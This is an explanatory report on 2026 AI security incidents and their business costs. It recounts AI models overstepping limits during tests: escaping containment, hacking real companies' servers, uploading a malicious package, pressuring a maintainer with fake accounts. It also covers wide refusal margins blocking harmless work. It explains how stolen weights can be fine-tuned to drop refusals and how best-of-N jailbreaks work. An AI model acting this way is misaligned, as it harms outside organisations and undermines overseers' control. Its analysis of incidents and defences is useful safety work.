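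After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that it had found three intrusions by its own models. A mistake in the network settings had left the models connected to the internet during tests run with an outside partner, Qianlong reports. They accessed real companies' servers and, in one case, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python code. Two of the affected companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

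Better settings would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because its models had a connection that should not have existed. They would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents had to find unknown flaws to escape. Detection was arguably worse in Anthropic's case, since neither the developer nor the two companies noticed at the time. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Those engineers could no longer build features for customers, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, diverted commercial resources because of a security failure.

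Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to an article carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Developers often hire outside testers because they do not want to be the only judges of their own models. But each tester needs access to a capable model and has to contain it, so outside testing can reduce safety risk while increasing security risk.

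The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

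OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unauthorised actions during tests at the institute. OpenAI reports that in one of them, the model used a login token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. The institute had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, and it considers this a possible cause. By leaving the token exposed, one developer's agent made it easier for another's to misbehave in a testing environment the companies shared.

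### From incidents to investigations

Within days of the Hugging Face incident, on July 23, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models on government orders. The break-in happened during a structured test, but the bill's reporting rules cover only serious events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

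Kahn reports that by the autumn OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, including attacks that affected US and Australian government websites and leaks of ChatGPT users' private images. OpenAI had found no effect on customer data from the Hugging Face incident, but that finding did not apply to the other cases. According to EdexLive, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on US government websites, and the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

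In mid-October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It was investigating possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in October that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

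The FTC's interest shows how a failure in a private test can become a legal risk. Customers took no part in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but they rely on what a developer tells them about safety and privacy. An incident gives a regulator reason to check whether those statements are true.

Failing to disclose an incident can also damage trust, because if outsiders reveal it, the developer has to explain its silence as well as the incident. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not made the episode public and promised to publish rules for reporting misbehaviour by its models.

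### Which costs did the break-in cause?

The Hugging Face incident explains only part of what went wrong at OpenAI that summer. Models were also getting better at hacking, which would have forced the company to spend more on security even without the incident. The order of events helps to separate the two causes.

| Cost | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research work halted in July | The break-in | OpenAI stopped the work immediately after the incident |
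| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The break-in | The pause began in late July, before the tests that raised concern about Astra |
| Largest training run on hold until August 28 | Both | The run was for a future version of Astra, and OpenAI wanted a more secure training environment |
| Astra's delay and limited release | Rising capability | OpenAI's safety framework required stronger safeguards, and Astra played no part in the break-in |
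| Wider monitoring | Both | The break-in exposed a gap, and OpenAI extended the monitoring further because of Astra |
| September pause | The second escape | OpenAI stopped work to fix the gap that the model had used |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Earlier concerns | The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |

OpenAI has given mixed accounts of whether the Hugging Face break-in prompted its new safeguards. On August 18 the company told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The same day, its head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything it was doing was intended to prevent a similar incident, as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. These statements are compatible if OpenAI was already planning some of the changes and the break-in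 made them urgent. But the company also has a reason to present the safeguards as preparation for a powerful new model, because that sounds better than repairing a mistake.

The case that capability, rather than the break-in, prompted stronger safeguards is strongest for Astra. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before the break-in. Given the August test results, the framework required the company to strengthen its safeguards whether or not any model had escaped. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the new requirements, which include isolated test environments, restricted internet access and monitoring. These are much the same as the repairs that followed the break-in.

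Even so, the break-in may have lengthened Astra's delay. OpenAI used lessons from the break-in to design Astra's safeguards, and turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a new test of whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Such tests take time to build and run, and OpenAI might not have thought of this one without the incident.

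The break-in and Astra's delay therefore both stem from how good OpenAI's models had become at hacking. Stopping the test on June 27 would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and the emergency shutdown in July. California would also have had no break-in to cite in its lawsuit. But OpenAI would still have had to restrict Astra in August, which it did 18 days after tracing the break-in to its own agents.

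This changes how much prevention would have been worth. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI spent $200 million on isolation and monitoring, $50 million on the emergency shutdown and $30 million on legal costs, for a total of $280 million. If Astra would have required the isolation and monitoring anyway, preventing the break-in would have saved OpenAI only about $80 million, plus whatever it lost by rushing that work. Prevention would also have spared Hugging Face its losses.

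## How does a security failure undo safety measures and commercial value?

In the Hugging Face break-in, misbehaving models led to a security breach, but a breach can also come first. A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without most of the developer's safeguards and gains a product the developer spent heavily to build. In 2026, intruders got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices and business systems, apparently without reaching the weights. Rivals also copied some of Claude's abilities that year by asking it millions of questions.

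### What a thief gets

When a customer sends a prompt to a commercial model, the developer's servers can screen it with classifiers, run the model, screen the answer and record the exchange under the customer's account. The screening and recording are separate from the model's weights, so a thief who loads the weights onto other computers can run the model without either.

| Safeguard | Where it operates | What happens after a theft |
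|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | The developer's servers | The thief does not run them |
| Monitoring | The developer's records of prompts and answers | The developer cannot see how the thief uses the copy |
| Customer vetting and account bans | The developer's account system | The thief does not need an account |
| Trained refusals | The weights | They still work at first, but the thief can train the copy to stop refusing |
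| Later repairs or withdrawal | The developer's servers | The copy does not change |

Refusals are weak protection once a model's weights are stolen, because they come from training and can be removed by more training. A thief can collect prompts that the model refuses, pair them with helpful answers, and train the copy on these pairs until it answers such prompts. This takes far less computing than the original training because the model already contains the knowledge needed to answer. The thief can also try any number of jailbreaks without anyone noticing.

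A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of its model. If it discovers six months after the theft that the model can help people make a weapon, it can add a classifier to its own product but not to the stolen copy.

Large models run on expensive specialised chips, so a small criminal group would find stolen weights harder to use than a government or rival developer would. A theft also adds less danger if anyone can already download a similar model. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, in the newsletter multipliercg, notes that the developers of most known frontier Chinese models publish the weights. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, so stolen weights are probably most dangerous when the model is new.

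A developer whose model weights are stolen can keep selling the model, but it is no longer the only company that can. In 2024, RAND, a US research institute, described the weights as an AI developer's "crown jewels" because they contain the results of its spending on data, algorithms and computing. A rival that sold a stolen model openly would risk being sued. It could more safely use the copy in private, for example to write code or train its own model.

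The theft also reduces the developer's lead, which leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to pause for three months to fix a safety problem. It would still be five months ahead after the pause. If a theft had cut its lead to two months, the same pause would leave it a month behind. The developer might still pause, but it would have more reason not to.

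### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for the security of model weights, with five levels defined by the attackers that a developer could keep out. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

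| Level | Attackers that the developer could keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the weights are a top priority |

Leading developers do not publicly state which security level they meet, according to the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on parts of SL4. If that is still roughly right, a capable state that made the weights a priority could probably steal them. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5, the highest level, into a standard that companies can adopt. But multipliercg points out that developers' security teams are also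 trying not to slow down model development.

The scale covers only the theft of weights, but outsiders can also get around a restricted release by gaining access to the model where it is hosted. In 2026, a group got into Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was offering only to selected users, by guessing where the company hosted it. The group used information from a hack of Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

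The group reportedly gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid detection by Anthropic. Monitoring therefore still limited what the intruders dared to do, and Anthropic could cut off their access if it found them. Neither safeguard would have worked if they had stolen the weights. The breach also hurt Mercor, which faced several class action lawsuits and lost business, including contracts that Meta paused.

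### Copying a model through its answers

A rival without a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they usually forbid competitors from doing so.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but gave no figures. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused the Qwen team at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, of a larger campaign using 25,000 accounts, as Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

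| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Coding, digital security |

These campaigns are hard to spot one account at a time. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account from April 22 to June 5, which would not be unusual for a programmer. Anthropic instead looks for groups of accounts that send similar prompts at coordinated times or share payment methods. Banning these accounts has limited effect because the services that resell access open new ones. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers'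 prompts with those of unrelated customers.

Copiers can also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would make copying a safety risk as well as a commercial one. This is plausible, because the copier does not get the classifiers and has no need to train its model on refusals. But the danger is smaller than with stolen weights, because the copier learns only from the answers it receives. Claude's safeguards apply to the copier's questions too, so instructions for making weapons would be hard to collect. Coding ability, which is also useful for hacking, is harder to withhold because customers pay for it.

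Anthropic also has an interest in how people see these campaigns, because the companies it accused are its competitors and it cites the copying as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Its figures measure how heavily the accounts used Claude, but not how much the rivals' models improved as a result.

Fear of foreign access can cost a developer sales even if nobody has copied the model. On June 12, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because it was concerned that China and other blacklisted countries could use them against the United States. Anthropic had sent its letter about Alibaba to two US senators two days earlier, but the timing does not prove that the letter prompted the restrictions. After the restrictions, Anthropic switched off public access to both models worldwide while it waited for clarification, Kundu reports. It later resumed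 selling Fable and released version 5.2 for general use in November.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. It was plugged into a USB port. The company put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed an engineer entering and checking behind the television, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty to a charge of intercepting private conversations.

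OpenAI said it had no sign that the former engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. But executives used the room to discuss technical research, product plans and commercial partnerships. In a court filing on November 23, prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on his computer, many of which included discussion of possible trade secrets. They also found a photograph of what appeared to be the confidential terms of a partnership, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*.

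His plans for the recordings are in dispute. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making them. His lawyer says that he has no special or covert ties to that government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. Prosecutors have also told the court that they know of no evidence that he engaged in espionage, stole trade secrets or acted for a foreign state. On November 24 a judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The court has set his trial for January 20.

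In an earlier case with a more direct accusation of theft, the US Justice Department announced charges in March 2024 against a Google engineer accused of moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. In both cases the accused was an employee, so defences against outside hackers would not have been enough.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

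Cathedral, a months-old company that sells AI security tools, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours as part of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The Washington Post first reported this on October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

Cathedral's researchers spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Their agents then found flaws in commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. Through these flaws, they reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

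Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. The researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the weights. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws.

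The two companies disagree about what the intrusion meant. Cathedral argues that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced companies. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good practice requires.

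Anthropic and Cathedral each have something to gain from their own version of events. Anthropic was about to ask investors for money. Cathedral sells security to companies and the US government, and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though connecting such software is difficult for every company.

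An earlier intrusion at OpenAI suggests that Anthropic's problem was not unusual. In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours. They spent less than $3,000 on AI, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026).

Infobae argues that developers guard their models closely but run the rest of the business on the same software as any other company, because an engineer who secures a sales program is not helping to train the next model. That describes the incentive well, but developers do not always follow it. Anthropic, for example, moved product engineers to security work that summer.

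Neither company has reported losing customers over these intrusions. But business systems can contain information about safeguards as well as sales. An attacker could learn from code how a classifier works and from staff messages which flaws are still unfixed. They could use this information to attack the model or steal its weights, much as the group that found Mythos used information from Mercor.

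### When secrecy hinders safety work

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Suppose 1,000 employees have access, and an attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of taking over any given employee's account (the figures are illustrative). If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of taking over at least one account that year. With 100 employees, the chance would be 9.5%.

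However, some of the 900 people who lose access may be safety researchers. They need to examine a model's internal activity to study how it reaches its answers, and they need to retrain it to learn how easily it unlearns refusals. They cannot do either through a chat window. Stricter limits on sharing information could also lead to more failures like OpenAI's in May, when one team's discovery did not reach the leaders of incident response.

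If a developer gives outside evaluators only the public product, it protects its secrets, but the evaluators may be unable to tell whether the model itself is safe or the classifiers are blocking its worst answers. Testing the model without classifiers requires access that a thief would also want. Developers could reasonably refuse this access to a tester with poor security, especially since Meta's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests involving outside companies.

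Defences against distillation can also hinder researchers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because copiers often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. Honest students and researchers must now pass these checks too. DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reveal its reasoning so that they could train on it. A developer could respond by hiding more of its model's reasoning, but outsiders would then have less evidence of whether the model was deceiving its users.

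Secrecy can also make it harder for staff to raise concerns. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager there, warned that the company was vulnerable. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had fired him for disclosing information and raising security concerns. OpenAI denied that his departure was related to whistleblowing, according to Smith in *The Morning After*. Outsiders cannot easily settle such a dispute because the evidence may be confidential.

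Monitoring employees creates the same conflict. In the OpenAI recording case, investigators found that the engineer had repeatedly looked up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Records of such searches help a company catch a spy, but they could also expose an employee who is collecting documents for a regulator.

Developers can reduce these conflicts by letting researchers work with the weights without being able to copy them. Researchers submit an experiment, the developer runs it on a secure computer, and they receive only the results. The developer can also limit how fast data leaves that computer. For illustration, if the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 230 days, while 1,000 pages of plain text would take about half a minute. The limit would therefore protect the weights while hardly delaying most research.

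A security measure that relies on stolen data being large would not protect ideas. The method for training a better model might fit in a few pages of notes or a recording of one meeting. Developers can keep such methods to a small group while sharing test results and known dangers more widely. This works less well when the method is what makes the model dangerous, because safety researchers then need to know about it too.

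A developer can give outsiders access to only the part they need to test. In *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack safeguards that it had not yet released, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics. The researchers did not need the weights to do this. But Anthropic chose both the participants and the subject of the tests, so the programme was not a substitute for an independent evaluation. Some developers have since given outside assessors access similar to that of employees.

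Staff who find a danger need a way to report it without publishing the company's secrets. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees can then share confidential evidence without giving it to competitors, but an internal report helps only if the people who receive it are willing to act.

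## When do safeguards and usage limits cost a developer its customers?

A developer can lose customers because of its safeguards as well as its failures. The risk is greatest when a safeguard blocks harmless work, when customers must hand over data they have promised to protect, or when a developer refuses a use that a powerful buyer insists on. Anthropic faced all three problems in 2026. Its sales still grew quickly that year, so it is hard to measure how much business it lost because of its safeguards.

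### The safety margin

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, 2026. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, with classifiers that screen for requests to find or exploit software flaws. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

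These requests are hard to sort because a programmer fixing a product and an intruder planning an attack may both ask a model to find flaws in code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful and those that could be either harmful or defensive. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate users.

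A wider margin catches more harmful requests, but it also catches more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives a million programming requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests that it blocks | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests that get through | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests that it blocks | 9,990 | 49,950 |

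The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks almost 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful request. That could be worthwhile if one of the 40 would have helped someone shut down a power grid, but not if the attackers could have got the same answers from a weaker model.

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 passed requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Passing them on limits the commercial damage, because the customer still gets an answer and pays Anthropic for it. But the share can be much higher for people whose work looks suspicious, such as security engineers. Osmani, a software engineer, rated Fable 5 the best tool available for some hard problems but found its guardrails a source of "real friction".

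Anthropic also had Fable 5 answer AI research requests with deliberately reduced effectiveness, without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but Fortune (2026) reported strong criticism of it the day after the launch. Customers who see a refusal can try another model, but a hidden restriction may make even customers it never affects wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

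### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Soon after the release, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on June 12 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

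After a US export-control order, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software could face interruptions even if all their staff were American. A developer able to verify nationality might have kept its American customers, but it would have had to ask all of them for identity documents.

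Officials cited national security but gave Anthropic no specific details in writing. The company understood that officials were worried about the jailbreak, and Kundu reported fears of Chinese misuse. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

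Anthropic also disputed that the bypass was dangerous. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic said the Amazon researchers had only gained access to work within the classifiers' safety margin, which is blocked even though it is unlikely to be dangerous.

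If so, the wide margin helped to create the incident. A rival's model could do the same work without a jailbreak, so nobody would have reported that work as a breach of safeguards. But the government had some reason to treat Fable 5 differently. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone who got past the outer safeguards would later get past the rest.

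Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order harmed defenders more than attackers. According to Defense One (2026), they also pointed out that Fable 5's protections against hacking were so aggressive that people in the field had joked about them on launch day, and asked for transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems. By June 16 the letter had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Many signatories were well placed to judge the bypass, although those at security companies may also have wanted to use the model in their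 own products.

Amazon's part in the affair was awkward because it was Anthropic's investor, reseller and rival at once. It had invested about $8 billion in the company and committed up to $25 billion more. It also develops its own models and sells other rival models through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Some analysts suspected that Amazon was happy to see a competitor in trouble. But some reports suggest that it told Anthropic about the bypass before going to the White House, and a recall would also reduce the value of its investment. The public evidence does not establish Amazon's motive.

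Anthropic worked with the government on a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers are interrupted more often. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The stricter classifier helped Anthropic get permission to sell the model again, but it did little to improve safety if Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new.

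The withdrawal slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by July, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). As a rough illustration, if Fable 5 would have earned 11% of Anthropic's revenue at the May rate, close to the model's share of business customers' spending after it returned, losing all of that for 19 days would have cost about $270 million. The true loss could be smaller, because customers could switch to Opus 4.8, or larger, if the order made them wary of depending on Anthropic.

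### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the dispute over Fable 5 arose because governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its June proposal would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
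- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily other people could find or obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might score higher on the other two criteria, since media reports suggest that the researchers only had to rephrase a question. The June proposal did not specify how to combine the scores or what total would justify withdrawing a model. These omissions matter a great deal when, as here, a technique is easy to use but achieves little.

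A common scale for scoring jailbreaks would help a developer decide which reports to deal with first, and would make it harder for a government to order a recall without giving reasons. But the companies drafting it sell AI models, so they would benefit from a scale that gives most jailbreaks low scores. Regulators would have more reason to trust the scores if someone outside those companies assigned them.

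### Thirty days of customers' prompts

Anthropic also added a data rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Many businesses had zero data retention contracts, under which the developer deletes their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. To use the new models, these businesses had to let Anthropic keep both for 30 days. The rule didn't affect consumers, whose data Anthropic already stored.

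The rule exists because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose, for illustration, that each version has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. A classifier that examines each request separately and then discards it would have no record that the attacker had tried 499 others. Spies and criminals can also divide a task among several accounts, or use login details stolen from an honest company.

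However, keeping the prompts creates a security risk. They may contain medical records, legal advice or details of unreleased products, and an intruder could steal them. Courts can also demand stored data. In the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data.

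Anthropic tried to reduce these dangers by limiting access to stored conversations. By default, its staff could not read them. A small group of approved reviewers could examine those that automated systems flagged, and a log they could not alter recorded each review. Anthropic deleted most of the data after 30 days but could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

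Tighter limits on access did not solve the problem for many regulated customers. Some must follow rules on who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, and even a trustworthy Anthropic reviewer would not qualify. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may also have to notify its own customers and amend their contracts. As a result, many businesses declined to use Fable 5.

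The rule, which was meant to help detect misuse, also prevented an outside test of Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, would not run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the benchmark's secret questions. The public therefore had less independent evidence about what the model could do.

Anthropic said in an August risk report that it expected the rule to be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, and warned that it could lose business if rivals did not adopt a similar rule. On August 19, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models and previewed another way to detect misuse. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would relax its rule. Anthropic had been designing an alternative with customers for some time, so OpenAI's announcement probably did not cause the change, but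 it showed customers that they could get zero retention from another developer.

### Moving the data out of the developer's reach

Anthropic's replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. OpenAI's system is Private Safety Processing. Both are meant to detect patterns across many requests without letting the developer's staff read those requests. The table draws on Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

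| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prompts stay | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's systems, or OpenAI's servers in encrypted form |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer |
| What looks for misuse | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Who receives the alerts | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI receives only the type and severity |
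| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, though OpenAI can act against the account |

The new arrangement satisfied at least some of the customers who had objected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, welcomed that the bank's logs would stay in its own systems under its own keys. Anthropic does not charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud providers for the storage.

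Software must still decrypt and read the prompts to check them, wherever the prompts are stored. As of August, neither company had published an independent audit or explained exactly how this would work. They also had not said what counts as unsafe use, or whether a court could demand logs from a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the developer.

Alerting the customer also works better against some threats than others. A bank would act on an alert that a criminal had stolen an employee's login, but a company set up to carry out cyberattacks would ignore it. Limiting the service to established businesses would reduce this danger. OpenAI's design does warn the developer, but the developer's staff cannot see the evidence unless the customer shares it, so they may struggle to tell a serious attack from a false alarm.

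It is also unclear how well either system would detect an attack spread over several companies' accounts. If each company holds its own data, someone must combine their signals, and a label such as "possible cyberattack" contains far less information than the prompts.

Anthropic accepted a temporary gap in its monitoring as well. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention while they waited for the new system, even though in June it had considered 30 days of data necessary for detecting serious misuse. It may have judged that large, regulated companies posed little danger for a few months, but the decision also made the models easier to sell. Anthropic said it would begin rolling out the new system in phases in autumn 2026.

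### The Pentagon's blacklisting

Anthropic lost a major customer over its usage limits. The US Defense Department started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later it demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Negotiations failed in February 2026, and in March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

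Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the department had used two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the administration's ban on Claude |
| April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the other designation during the case |
| August 27 | California court | Struck down the designation under the first law as retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
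| September 25 | D.C. appeals court | Upheld the designation under the second law, by two votes to one |

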